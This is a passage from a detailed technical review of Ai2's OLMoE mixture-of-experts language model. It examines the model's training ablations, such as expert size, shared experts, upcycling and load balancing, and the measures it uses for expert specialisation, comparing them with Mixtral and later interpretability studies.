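| Llama 2 7B | 6.7 | 6.7 | 46.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 6.9 | 6.9 | 54.9 |
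| Qwen1.5 MoE | 2.7 | 14 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 8.0 | 66.9 |

In 2024 this made OLMoE the best model with fewer than 2 billion active parameters, and it roughly matched Ai2's dense model with five times as many. But data probably accounts for more of its 22-point lead over OLMo-1B than the architecture does. DCLM-1B, a dense model from the group that built the web data in OLMoE-Mix, scores 16 points above OLMo-1B. Muennighoff and colleagues note that this group chose its filters by testing which ones raised scores on MMLU and similar benchmarks. They also trained the same model on OLMoE-Mix and on Ai2's previous data, and the new mix gave clear gains, the largest on MMLU.

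After fine-tuning, OLMoE averaged 57.7 on seven tests, compared with 57.3 for Qwen's chat model and 57.0 for DeepSeek's. Those margins are small, and the three teams fine-tuned on different data. Most of OLMoE's mathematical ability came from fine-tuning, which raised its score on grade-school word problems from 3.0% to 45.5%.

The OLMoE team lists four limitations: the model is small, it trained on a third as many tokens as Llama 3, it handles only text, and its data is almost all English. With so little data in other languages, OLMoE is poorly suited to retesting OpenMoE's finding that routing differs between natural languages.

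In January 2025 Ai2 replaced the model with a better one. The first stage used the same data mix, but the team annealed the new model on a curated selection that was 17.5% mathematics and 16.7% instruction data. The average over ten benchmarks rose from 71.1 to 72.7, although scores fell slightly on two tests of everyday reasoning. A newer fine-tuning recipe then raised the chat model's average on a different set of twelve benchmarks from 39.8 to 49.8. Just over half of that gain came from safety tests and the grade-school problems. Both versions are called OLMoE, so a study can be reproduced only if it gives the release date, 0924 or 0125.

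### Three times fewer tokens, twice the speed

Each ablation in the OLMoE paper changes one setting and comes with public logs and configurations. The team adopted successful settings along the way, so the baseline differs between experiments and scores from separate experiments are not comparable. They report no repeats with other random seeds and warn that some results might change under other settings.

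In the first ablation, the team tested whether the experts were worth having by training a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and an MoE with 1.3 billion active and 6.9 billion total parameters. Each model trained on 128 GPUs for 130 billion tokens. The MoE reached the dense model's final quality after about a third of the tokens, but it ran more slowly because handling 6.9 billion parameters in memory takes time. Each GPU processed 23,600 tokens per second for the MoE and 37,500 for the dense model.

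At those speeds, the dense run took about seven and a half hours. The MoE needed about 43 billion tokens to match the dense model, which took about four hours. Ai2's announcement calls this "2× faster", while the threefold figure refers to the saving in arithmetic. A developer who pays for GPU time gets only the twofold saving, though the team thinks better software could close the gap.

The most thorough check on these ablations is the study by Li and colleagues, whose 2,000 runs used OLMoE's data and an architecture loosely based on OLMoE's. Their models were much smaller, with at most 300 million active parameters, and were trained on only about 20 tokens per active parameter, compared with roughly 4,000 for OLMoE. They report that even badly configured MoEs often beat dense models from 50 million active parameters upwards.

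One table in their paper does not fit this. It covers a dense model and an MoE with 50 million active parameters, each trained five times. The MoE has the higher average loss, 5.70 against 5.38, so either the columns are swapped or the MoE did worse than the dense model. Li and colleagues released their code and data, so an outsider could check which with little compute.

### Many small experts

Muennighoff and colleagues next varied the number of experts while keeping the active and total parameters fixed, so that more experts meant smaller ones. With 8 experts and 1 active, a layer can process a token in 8 ways. With 32 experts of a quarter the size and 4 active, it can choose among

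$$\binom{32}{4}=35{,}960$$

combinations, and with 64 experts and 8 active there are about 4.4 billion. Scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, improved by around 10% from the first design to the second, and by another 1 to 2% from the second to the third.

The large first gain, 10%, may have little to do with smaller experts. OLMoE's 8-expert design had one active expert, and Li and colleagues found that models with a single active expert fell below the trend for all other models. They suspect that the router learns poorly when each token updates only one expert's scores, because it never has to compare two chosen experts. The gain therefore combines the effect of smaller experts with that of activating more than one. A comparison that started from two active experts would separate these effects.

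Li and colleagues also found that the best expert size shrinks as the number of active parameters grows. At 50 million active parameters, the best experts were a quarter to half the size of the dense feed-forward layer. At 110 million they were an eighth to a quarter, and at 300 million an eighth or less. OLMoE's experts are an eighth of the dense size at 1.3 billion active parameters, so the trend supports small experts and suggests that even smaller ones would have been better. An earlier scaling study by Krajewski and colleagues also favored smaller experts and predicted 256 experts for OLMoE's budget. Muennighoff and colleagues stayed at 64 because the gains from adding experts were shrinking and because the prediction assumed a much shorter training run for a model of that size.

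OLMoE stores eight times as many expert parameters as it uses for each token. Li and colleagues still saw improvement at 128 times, so more experts would probably have improved OLMoE, but they would also have required more memory.

### Who chooses whom

OLMoE selects experts for each token. The alternative, *expert choice*, selects a fixed number of tokens from the text for each expert. This balances the load perfectly and makes a load-balancing loss unnecessary, but some tokens may get no expert. It is also a problem when the model generates text, because tokens are produced one at a time and the selection can't include tokens that don't exist yet. Li and colleagues add that the routing of an early token depends on later ones, which leaks information the model shouldn't have.

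Muennighoff and colleagues compared token choice with expert choice in models with 8 experts in every second layer and an average of two experts per token. Token choice scored better on every task for the same number of training tokens, but expert choice ran about 20% faster, at 29,400 tokens per second per GPU against 24,400.

Expert choice had performed better than token choice in the paper that introduced it. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the difference in results to their own version of token choice, which drops no tokens and which they expected to beat the version in the original comparison. This is plausible, since Li and colleagues found that dropless routing gave small but consistent gains except at very large numbers of experts, though they did not test expert choice.

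### Shared experts

DeepSeek used a shared expert that is always active, reasoning that all tokens need some of the same knowledge, such as basic grammar. If one expert learns it, the others don't each have to, and have more room to specialise. DeepSeek's researchers had reported that this helped.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained two models with equal active and total parameters. One had 32 ordinary experts, of which the router picked 4. The other had 31 ordinary experts, of which the router picked 3, plus one shared expert that was always on. (One sentence in the paper describes the test as one shared and one routed expert against two routed ones, but the caption and the arithmetic agree on 32 and 31.) The model with the shared expert performed slightly worse.

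The team explains this by counting combinations. With one expert fixed, the router can choose only

$$\binom{31}{3}=4{,}495$$

sets of experts instead of 35,960, a loss of seven-eighths. In their view this loss of flexibility cancels whatever the shared expert gains by storing common knowledge.

The explanation is less well supported than the result. In the team's own experiment on expert size, moving from 32 to 64 experts multiplied the number of combinations by more than 100,000 but improved scores by only 1 or 2%, so an eightfold decrease should hardly matter. The data fit a simpler explanation equally well, that a shared expert makes little difference at this size in either direction.

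Muennighoff and colleagues agree with the idea behind shared experts. They think some experts should be active more often than others, perhaps always, but would like the router to learn which ones. The load-balancing loss prevents this by penalising uneven use. DeepSeek's design avoids the penalty by taking one expert out of the router's control. Testing the team's approach would require training without that loss, and they had not found a way to do so without most experts going unused.

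Li and colleagues tested shared experts far more widely and also found no benefit. They tried shared experts half, a quarter and an eighth the size of the dense layer, with many arrangements of the other experts, including layers that mixed experts of two sizes. Their work replicates OLMoE's result in different models at several scales, but it uses the same training data, so a peculiarity of that mix could affect both.

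Li and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies that reached different conclusions from theirs. In a scaling study, Zhao and colleagues argue that shared experts are essential and that about seven active experts is best at any scale. Li and colleagues suspect that the study fitted too complicated a formula to too narrow a range of models. Tian and colleagues recommend much smaller experts than Li and colleagues do, who attribute the difference to Tian's study tying the size of the experts to their number. Li and colleagues did not rerun either study, so these explanations remain suggestions.

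There is good evidence that leaving out shared experts does not hurt models with up to about a billion active parameters. The evidence for larger models is thin, since Li and colleagues stopped at 300 million and OLMoE is a single data point at 1.3 billion. Developers of larger models, including Instella-MoE's, still use shared experts.

### Starting from a dense model

The second disagreement with earlier work concerns sparse upcycling, which starts the experts as copies of a dense model's feed-forward layer. The developer adds a router and continues training, and the copies gradually diverge. The method is appealing because the MoE inherits everything the dense model has learned.

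Komatsuzaki and colleagues, who introduced upcycling, reported that it had a long-lasting advantage over training an MoE from scratch. According to Muennighoff and colleagues' summary, the MoE trained from scratch caught up only after using 120% of the dense model's compute. If the dense model had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, an MoE trained from scratch would need 2.4 trillion to match an upcycled model trained on another 400 billion.

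Muennighoff and colleagues took OLMo-1B after 2 trillion tokens of training, converted it into an MoE with 8 experts, 2 of them active, and trained it on another 610 billion tokens. They also trained an MoE of the same design from random weights on 610 billion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up with the converted one after about 500 billion tokens, or 25% of the dense model's compute, and was ahead at around 600 billion.

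The OLMoE paper gives reasons why its result differs from that of Komatsuzaki and colleagues, who used expert-choice routing and encoder-decoder models, in which one half reads the input and the other half writes the output. OLMoE uses token-choice routing and a single stack that does both. OLMo-1B had also been trained for much longer than is usual for its size. Its weights had probably settled into a good solution for a dense model, and copies of such weights may have little room to develop in different directions.

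To help the copies diverge, the team tried replacing half of the weights in each copy with random numbers, following a similar step by the developers of Qwen2's MoE. After 700 billion tokens, the model without this noise was still slightly ahead of the one with it. If the copies' initial similarity was the problem, noise should have helped, so the result is mild evidence against the team's explanation. A better test would be a new training run that upcycles an earlier, less trained copy of the same dense model, to see whether the advantage lasts longer.

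Upcycling also carries over the dense model's design choices. OLMo-1B lacked two features that made training more stable in the team's other experiments: QK-norm, which rescales vectors inside the attention layer, and a modified way of choosing the random starting weights. A developer could add QK-norm to an upcycled model and continue training, but could no longer change the starting weights. Both MoEs in the comparison used the old settings, so neither had an unfair advantage. In practice, a model trained from scratch could use the better settings, which would make upcycling look worse than it does here.

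An MoE trained from scratch needed half a trillion tokens to catch up with one upcycled from a dense model trained on two trillion. Upcycling still helps someone who already has a dense model and has compute for only a short run. OLMoE's planned run was two and a half times as long as the dense model's, so the team started from scratch. Li and colleagues did not test upcycling, and the 25% figure comes from this one pair of runs.

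In the OpenMoE paper, Xue and colleagues had suggested training a dense model first and upcycling it, so that the router would pay more attention to context. The OLMoE experiment gives less reason to expect this to improve model quality. It doesn't show whether upcycling would change the router's attention to context, because the team compared the two MoEs' scores and not how they assigned tokens.

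### Training without the load-balancing loss

The team also trained a model without the load-balancing loss. The router in the first layer initially sent every token to the same expert. After a few billion tokens it began to use a second expert, while the others received almost nothing. Prediction error was higher than in the run with the loss from early in training. Muennighoff and colleagues used the usual weight of 0.01 for the loss and did not test others. Li and colleagues tested 0.01 and 0.0001 and found that the smaller weight, used alone, balanced the load less well and gave the worst results, which supports the team's choice.

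In fine-tuning, by contrast, leaving out the load-balancing loss raised the average benchmark score from 52.8 to 54.0 after instruction training, and from 57.1 to 57.7 after a further stage that trains on people's preferences between answers. Without the loss, experts could fall out of use again, so the team measured the loss on several kinds of text before and after instruction training.

With 8 active experts, the formula gives 8 for perfect balance. General web text was close to that, at 9.09 before and 9.13 after. The instruction data barely changed, from 12.22 to 12.16. Only code became noticeably less balanced, rising from 13.85 to 14.85. The router had largely settled by fine-tuning, as it had in OpenMoE, so removing the loss did little harm. The gains in benchmark scores are small enough to be noise, but anyone can use the public models to repeat the measurements on more tests.

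The team also confirmed that the router z-loss made training smoother and slightly improved the model, with a 2% loss of speed. Li and colleagues saw little effect when they removed it from their small models, but they kept it because the instabilities it addresses generally appear above a billion active parameters. OLMoE has 1.3 billion, so the two results are compatible.

Most of the other ablations test settings that dense models also have. Replacing the simple normalisation in OLMo's layers with the more common RMSNorm slowed training by 15% but improved the model, probably because the old version produced frequent spikes in the gradients. The team capped the gradients to prevent very large weight updates, but capping also distorts them. QK-norm reduced training speed by almost 10%. Adding Reddit text or FLAN, a collection of instruction data, to the pretraining mix did not consistently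 improve the model, although Ai2 later put FLAN into the annealing mix for the January 2025 model. Nathan Lambert, one of the model's developers, wrote on release day in Interconnects' *OLMoE and the hidden simplicity in training better foundation models* that better models come from many small wins, with no quick tricks.

### An effect that took 450 billion tokens to appear

The experiment on starting weights shows that a short training run can miss problems that appear later. Before training, developers fill the model with random numbers, usually from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The team compared this with a truncated curve that excludes numbers beyond ±0.06, three standard deviations from zero. The two differ in only about one weight in 370. The two runs looked alike until around 450 billion tokens, when the model with the ordinary starting weights began to diverge.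 The truncated version stayed stable, and the team adopted it for OLMoE.

A rerun that stopped at 130 billion tokens, where the comparison with the dense model ended, would have found no difference. Li and colleagues trained their largest models on about 6 billion tokens, so their study could not have revealed an effect like this one, and they kept the z-loss for the same reason. Longer training did reverse a result in their study on a smaller scale. Their MoEs with 10 and 20 million active parameters did not beat dense models under the standard budget, but did when trained on 20 and 5 times as much data, respectively.

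More recently, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained over 670 MoEs with up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs each and found that the range of nearly optimal designs widened with the compute budget. OLMoE took about a hundred times as much compute as the largest of these models. If the trend continues to that scale, a developer who copies OLMoE's settings loses little even where they aren't the best. But they used 288 experts per layer with 8 active in every model, so their results don't test OLMoE's choice of 64 experts per layer. A design that is nearly optimal on average can also diverge late in a long training run.

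Wan and colleagues criticise studies that change only the MoE settings, since this assumes that those settings don't interact with the rest of the model. The objection applies to OLMoE's ablations, which changed one thing at a time. Muennighoff and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee every choice was right.

The logs of both runs behind the starting-weights result are public, so anyone can confirm that one diverged and see when. It is harder to establish that the starting weights caused the divergence, because a single run can fail by bad luck. Lambert wrote that the line between a state-of-the-art model and a failed run "can often be a coin flip" across the industry. Ruling out luck would take several runs of each kind with different random seeds, all continued past 450 billion tokens. At the speed Ai2 measured for its MoE, each would need about 5,300 GPU-hours.

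## How OLMoE measures expert specialisation

Muennighoff and colleagues studied what the experts in the finished OLMoE model specialise in without training it further. They fed text through saved copies of the model and recorded which 8 of the 64 experts the router picked for each token in each layer. From these records they computed four measures. Router saturation shows when the router's choices settled during training. Expert co-activation shows which experts tend to run together. Domain specialisation shows which kinds of text each expert receives, and vocabulary specialisation shows which individual tokens it receives. They measured domain specialisation on text from several sources, and the other three mostly on a random 0.5% of the validation set of C4, a public collection of web pages.

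### Router saturation

Router saturation is the share of an earlier checkpoint's expert choices that the final model also makes on the same text:

$$\text{saturation}(t)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\frac{|\mathcal{E}_n^{(t)}\cap\mathcal{E}_n^{(T)}|}{k}$$

Here $M$ is the number of tokens, $\mathcal{E}_n^{(t)}$ is the set of $k$ experts that the checkpoint from time $t$ selects for token $n$, and $\mathcal{E}_n^{(T)}$ is the set that the final model selects. The numerator is the number of experts in both sets.

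Suppose a layer has four experts and $k=2$. For three tokens, the early checkpoint picks experts {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 4}, and the final model picks {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 3}. The overlaps are 2, 1 and 0, so saturation is 3/6, or 50%. A router that picked two of the four experts at random would also average 50%, so this score is no better than chance. In OLMoE the chance level is 8/64, or 12.5%. Counting only the highest-ranked expert lowers the chance level to 1/64, or about 1.6%.

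Those chance levels assume that every expert handles the same number of tokens. If a few experts handled many more than the rest, more matches would occur by chance. This makes little difference on web text, where OLMoE's load is nearly balanced and the chance level is roughly 14%.

In the earliest checkpoint tested, up to about 60% of the router's top-8 expert choices already matched the final model's, depending on the layer. At 40% of training, up to about 80% matched. The choice of highest-ranked expert settled more slowly, so the set of eight stabilised before the order within it.

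Muennighoff and colleagues place the earliest checkpoint at 1% of training, but it comes from step 5,000 of about 1.22 million, or 0.4%. Routing therefore settled even sooner than they state. This agrees with the early routing that Xue and colleagues saw in OpenMoE and narrows the timing, because OLMoE's first checkpoint comes much earlier in training. Ai2 saved no checkpoints between the start and step 5,000, so studying that period would require a new training run. The period after 40% of training, when at least a fifth of the routing choices still changed, is easier to study because Ai2 released more than 140 checkpoints from it that the analysis did not use.

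Routing settled sooner in later layers than in early ones, and layer 0, the first, was much slower than all the others. DeepSeek's researchers had found that load balancing also converges slowly in the first layer, so they put no experts there. Muennighoff and colleagues think the two observations are linked, because if the router keeps changing where it sends tokens, one expert can suddenly receive far more than the rest.

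Even at 100% saturation, the router could still be learning, because the probabilities that scale each expert's output can change while the choice of experts stays the same. The choice of experts can also change when the router doesn't, because training changes the rest of the model, which produces the vectors the router scores.

### Expert co-activation

Co-activation is the share of one expert's tokens that another expert in the same layer also processes:

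$$\text{co-activation of } i \text{ with } j=\frac{C_{ij}}{C_i}$$

$C_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ processes, and $C_{ij}$ is the number that experts $i$ and $j$ both process. If expert 1 processes 100 tokens, expert 3 processes 400, and they share 60, the co-activation of expert 1 with expert 3 is 60%, but the co-activation of expert 3 with expert 1 is 15%.

Muennighoff and colleagues give no chance level for this measure, but the model's design determines it. Whenever an OLMoE expert is active, exactly 7 of the other 63 are too. Its average co-activation with them is therefore 7/63, or about 11%, however the router assigns tokens, and only departures from that average are informative.

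*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of experts appear together for about 0.0002 of tokens in models that run 4 of 256 experts, and concludes that the router selects experts largely independently. This figure doesn't support that conclusion, because each token activates 6 of the 32,640 possible pairs, so the average over all pairs is 0.00018 under any routing. The paper also uses OLMoE's terms "router saturation" and "vocabulary specialisation" for different quantities, both based on entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread), so its figures can't be compared with OLMoE's.

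The team plotted co-activation, or how often two experts run together, for only the 32 highest-scoring experts in each layer of OLMoE. Even among those, most pairs were weakly linked, though layers 7 and 15 had several groups of two or three experts that often ran together. Experts 23 and 48 in layer 7 had a co-activation of 60%, more than five times the average, and both handle connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore".

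The team suggests that the small number of strong links may mean there is little redundancy between experts. That inference is weak, because two experts could store the same knowledge but never run together if they apply it to different tokens. The measure is more useful for engineering, since placing experts that often run together on the same processor reduces the traffic between processors.

### Domain specialisation

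Domain specialisation is the share of a domain's tokens that reach a given expert:

$$\text{domain specialisation}(E_i,D)=\frac{N^{(k)}_{E_i,D}}{N_D}$$

Expert $i$'s score for a domain $D$, such as arXiv papers or GitHub code, is $N^{(k)}_{E_i,D}/N_D$, where $N_D$ is the number of tokens from that domain and $N^{(k)}_{E_i,D}$ is the number of those for which the expert is among the top $k$. With 8 of 64 experts active, even routing would send 125 of every 1,000 arXiv tokens to each expert. An expert that received 400 of them would score 40%, about three times the score under even routing. The evidence for specialisation is a score that differs between domains, since an expert that took 90% of the tokens from every source would be a generalist.

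OLMoE has many such differences. The first expert in layer 0 receives nearly every arXiv token. In layer 7, code from GitHub and papers from arXiv often go to the same experts. Tokens from C4, which contains web pages on all subjects, are spread much more evenly across the experts, which is the purpose of the load-balancing loss.

The arXiv result is hard to explain by token identity alone, though token identity decided most of the routing in OpenMoE. Words like "the" and "of" are common in both scientific papers and web pages. If an expert gets almost all the tokens from papers but only an ordinary share from web pages, the router must be responding partly to the surrounding text. It could do so even in layer 0, because one round of attention comes before the experts. Anyone could test this on the released weights by comparing which experts receive "the" in the two kinds of text.

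Muennighoff and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the experts' knowledge overlaps little. An expert that never runs on a domain can be deleted without any effect on that domain. For the other experts, routing counts show only where tokens go, not what each expert contributes. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) intervened on experts in OLMoE and two other MoEs and found that no routing statistic predicted which experts mattered.

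### Vocabulary specialisation

The fourth measure has the same form as the third, with a single vocabulary entry in place of a domain:

$$\text{vocabulary specialisation}(E_i,x)=\frac{N^{(k)}_{x,E_i}}{N_x}$$

$N_x$ is the number of times token $x$ occurs, and the numerator is the number of those occurrences that the router sends to expert $i$. The team mostly used $k=1$, which includes only the highest-ranked expert for each occurrence, so the chance level is 1.6%. If "Tuesday" occurs 20 times and expert 37 ranks first for 18 of them, its score for that token is 90%. Even routing would give each expert about a third of one occurrence.

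The measure has an input version and an output version. When the model processes "on" in the phrase "on Tuesday", it routes that token to particular experts. The input version counts this routing decision under "on", while the output version counts it under the next token, either the one in the text or the one the model predicts.

Vocabulary specialisation was higher in later layers, which also followed the predicted next token more closely than the token being read. Muennighoff and colleagues explain that early layers have less information about the next token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also reports that OLMoE's late-layer experts each favour narrow sets of words in the model's output. Xue and colleagues had studied mainly the input token in OpenMoE, so their analysis would have missed specialisation by output token.

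These are three of the experts in layer 7, with some of the tokens for which they scored highest:

| Expert | Input tokens | Predicted next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Sunday, Tuesday, Olympic, Christmas (all 100%) | days (91%), anniversary (90%), week (84%) |
| 3 | brother (91%), daughter (78%), father (72%) | mother (35%), girl (28%), married (27%) |
| 4 | sq (89%), PCR (46%), median (41%) | GHz (71%), pixels (56%), cm (46%) |

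The table also helps to explain the domain results. Expert 3 is among the three most used experts in layer 7 on books, which mention families far more often than scientific papers do. Expert 4, which seems to handle measurements, is used heavily on arXiv and GitHub but not on books.

The percentages are less certain than they look, because the team listed the highest scores among all tokens that appeared at least 10 times. A token that goes to an expert 80% of the time has about a one in nine chance of going there all 10 times if it appears 10 times, and ten mentions of "Olympic" may all come from one web page. About 40% of the tokens that one expert received at least 8 times in GitHub code went to it nearly every time, which is more convincing because it covers more tokens.

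### The comparison with Mixtral

The team also applied the measures to Mixtral, which runs 2 of its 8 experts for each token. Even routing would send 25% of tokens to each expert, and Mixtral's experts each received close to that share in every domain and layer the team examined. Mixtral also showed weaker vocabulary specialisation than OLMoE.

Mixtral's developers, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), had reached the same result in *Mixtral of Experts*. They compared expert choices across subsets of The Pile, a large public text collection, and were surprised to find no obvious patterns by topic. Expert choices were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems. The routing was not random, though. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, and in a middle layer two neighbouring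 tokens shared a first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, against 12.5% by chance.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that sparse upcycling caused the difference, since Mixtral's experts reportedly all started as copies from the dense Mistral 7B.

Two models cannot establish this, because they differ in much more than their starting weights. Mixtral has about seven times as many total parameters, an eighth as many experts per layer, and training data in several languages. The number of experts alone might matter. An expert that has to take a quarter of all tokens will probably handle many unrelated kinds, and their subjects could average out. *ReMoE* (2024) also found roughly even use across domains in a small standard MoE with 8 experts. With a different routing rule, though, 8 experts did specialise, and one of them received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the question-and-answer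 site Stack Exchange. Muennighoff and colleagues also suggest that earlier models didn't specialise because the load-balancing loss forces all experts into equal use. OLMoE was trained with that loss and specialised anyway, so the loss can't be the full explanation.

The proper test is to train models that differ only in their initial weights. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) did this with 8 experts, 2 of them active, as in Mixtral. They trained one model from random weights and upcycled others from a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, then applied OLMoE's domain method to Japanese text, English text and code. The model trained from scratch had experts for particular kinds of text, and the plainly upcycled one did not. Upcycling with half of each expert's hidden units reset to random values restored the specialisation.

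This is good evidence that upcycling can suppress domain specialisation, and that 8 experts are enough for specialisation to appear. The evidence applies imperfectly to Mixtral, because under one form of load balancing the plainly upcycled model sent every token to the same two experts, whereas Mixtral uses all eight about equally. In this experiment, specialised experts also did not guarantee a better model. After 500 billion tokens, the model trained from scratch averaged 34.5 on twelve tasks, compared with 37.4 for the plainly upcycled model, whose experts were unspecialised, and 40.3 for the partly reset model.

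An outsider could run a similar check on OLMoE's upcycling experiment, where Muennighoff and colleagues compared only the losses and benchmark scores of the two models. The Allen Institute for AI published the converted model that the upcycled run started from, along with its configuration. Repeating the runs would take roughly 7,000 GPU-hours each at OLMoE's training speed.

### What an outsider needs for each measure

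| Measure | Files needed | Possible for Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Router saturation | Final weights and at least one earlier checkpoint | No, since Mistral released only the finished model |
| Expert co-activation | Final weights | Yes |
| Domain specialisation | Final weights, and text sorted by source | Yes |
| Vocabulary specialisation | Final weights | Yes |

Three of the four measures therefore work on any open-weight MoE, and none strictly needs the training data. The data can help explain a result. To investigate why one expert receives nearly all arXiv text, a researcher can look up that OLMoE trained on 21 billion tokens of it and read the documents. Showing that this share of the data produced the expert would require training another model on a different mix.

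Readers can check the team's calculations without a GPU. Allen Institute for AI's *analysis_olmoe*, a download of about 2 gigabytes, contains the recorded routing statistics for the final model and the four earlier checkpoints, and the scripts that turn them into the published results are public. Running the model on a larger or different sample of text requires one GPU.

All the OLMoE results describe a single training run, so they can't show whether the same kinds of expert would emerge again. The model Nakamura and colleagues trained from scratch supports the general finding that experts specialise by domain, but it can't show whether another OLMoE would also send nearly all its arXiv tokens to one expert in layer 0. Much of the routing settles by step 5,000, so a useful first test would be to train the same recipe with a new random seed only up to that point, which would take about 250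 GPU-hours.

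## What later studies of released models say about specialisation

Muennighoff and colleagues studied specialisation in a model they trained themselves. Since 2025, groups that trained none of these models have continued the debate using released files. Some conclude that experts hardly specialise by subject. Others find specialisation in something narrower than a subject, or in parts smaller than an expert. These groups often use the same word for different measurements, and only a few of their results conflict.

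### Whether the same experts serve every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, handles most of the processing whatever the subject. They looked for such a group in OLMoE, in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 ordinary experts and two shared ones per layer, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts and runs 8.

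The study sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains, such as mathematics, chemistry, and business and law. For each question it recorded the probability that the router gave each expert, usually at the last token only, and averaged these probabilities within each domain. An expert became a candidate if it ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains. The committee consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average rank and consistency of rank.

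Two of OLMoE's 64 experts held 30% of the routing weight in a middle layer, and three experts held 44% in an early and a late layer. In a late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts held 70.5%, although that model already has shared experts for common work. The members of these groups, called committees, serve nearly all domains by definition, so the size of their shares is more informative than the existence of committees.

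The top-ranked experts also barely changed between domains. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of experts two sets share divided by the number in either set. Two sets of eight with seven members in common score 7/9, or 0.78, and two random sets of eight out of 64 score about 0.07. OLMoE averaged 0.87 over all pairs of domains.

The last token of an exam question is an odd place to measure this. Researchers usually pose MMLU questions in a fixed layout that ends with "Answer:". If these prompts did too, the router received the same token at the end of every question, and token identity could explain much of the overlap. The figures also can't apply to OLMoE's routing of ordinary text. If three experts with 44% of the routing weight processed every token, the load-balancing loss in that layer would be at least 64 × 0.44, or 28. Muennighoff and colleagues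 measured about 9 on web text, where 8 is perfect balance. Wang and colleagues add supplementary results on C4 web pages, but averaging the router's probabilities over every token would be a more direct check, which anyone with the weights can run.

The committee's membership also depends on how many experts the model runs per token. When OLMoE ran 6 experts per token instead of 8, only 39% of the original members remained, and with 4 only 17% did. With 12 or 16, fewer than 30% remained.

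To test whether the committee matters, they suppressed its members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. MMLU accuracy fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle one and 3% for a late one, and more than a third of the questions got no answer. Removing experts that carry more than half of a layer's weight would probably do damage whether or not they formed a stable group. The authors acknowledge that they did not try the obvious control of suppressing other experts that the router uses equally often.

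The committee study also found that in OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" went to the same committee experts in several domains, while technical terms were scattered across experts. The study concludes that the committee handles grammar and the framing of questions. The result also fits the token-based routing that Xue and colleagues found in OpenMoE, and explaining it doesn't require a theory of a central committee.

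Later work on released models suggests that load-balancing losses hold models back by working against a natural concentration of tokens on a few experts. Measurements on a finished model cannot test this. In the one relevant training run, OLMoE's ablation, the model trained without the loss predicted text worse than the one trained with it.

### What share of a subject and share of an expert mean

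Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested for domain experts more directly. They repeated the Mixtral developers' experiment on gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer and runs 4. They passed about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of The Pile through the model and computed each expert's preference for each subset:

$$\text{preference}(E_i,u)=\frac{p(u\mid E_i)}{p(u)}=\frac{p(E_i\mid u)}{p(E_i)}$$

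Here $p(u\mid E_i)$ is the fraction of expert $i$'s tokens that come from subset $u$, and $p(u)$ is how much of the whole sample the subset makes up. An expert that is indifferent to a subset scores 1, because it processes the same proportion of that subset as of the text overall. The second form follows from Bayes' rule. Its numerator, the share of the subset's tokens that reach the expert, is OLMoE's domain specialisation score. For example, an expert that receives 400 of every 1,000 arXiv tokens and 125 of every 1,000 tokens overall has a preference of 3.2.

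Lasy and colleagues found that most preferences in gpt-oss-20b were close to 1 in the early, middle and late layers they tested. A few experts strongly preferred GitHub code or arXiv papers. If each subset had its own dedicated experts, most values would be near 0 and a few would be very high. Lasy and colleagues did not see that pattern, and they take this as evidence against domain experts. They note that the real domains might cut across the Pile's subsets. A layer also has 512 combinations of expert and subset, so a few real specialists would hardly change the overall distribution.

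This result and OLMoE's domain specialisation can both be true, because arXiv papers make up only about 0.5% of OLMoE's training mix. An expert with a preference of 3.2 for them would get about 1.7% of its tokens from arXiv. Even the layer-0 expert that receives nearly every arXiv token would get only about 4% of its tokens from there, if its overall load is average. Muennighoff and colleagues measured how strongly scientific papers are concentrated in particular experts, while sceptics often argue from the fact that most of the tokens those experts process come from other text.

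The two models may also differ. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict an expert's selection from the identity of the current token alone. They measured the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses correct cases or flags wrong ones. F1 was 0.56 in a layer of OLMoE and 0.30 in a layer of gpt-oss-20b, so token identity predicted routing much better in OLMoE. They published the Pile test for gpt-oss-20b but not for OLMoE, although running it would require only the released weights.

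### Whether one description fits an expert

Each layer has fewer experts than there are kinds of text, so each expert must handle several. The router could give an expert related kinds, such as anatomy and diseases, or unrelated ones. Lasy and colleagues argue that it gives each expert unrelated kinds, which they call *superposed specialisation*.

To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a long list of features, using only a few for each token. Researchers can often label a feature by reading the texts where it is active. The autoencoders for OLMoE had 32,768 features, with 32 active per token, and were trained on the model's vectors for 100 million tokens from its released training mix. The ones for gpt-oss-20b were already public.

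For each expert, they picked the 20 features that did most to get it selected. A language model described each feature, and they sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one coherent subject should have all its features in one group. Twenty random features would fall into about 16.6 groups on average:

$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6$$

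The real averages were 10.8 groups in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. One expert handled C preprocessor directives as well as spices and herbs, and another handled both medical conditions and electronic components.

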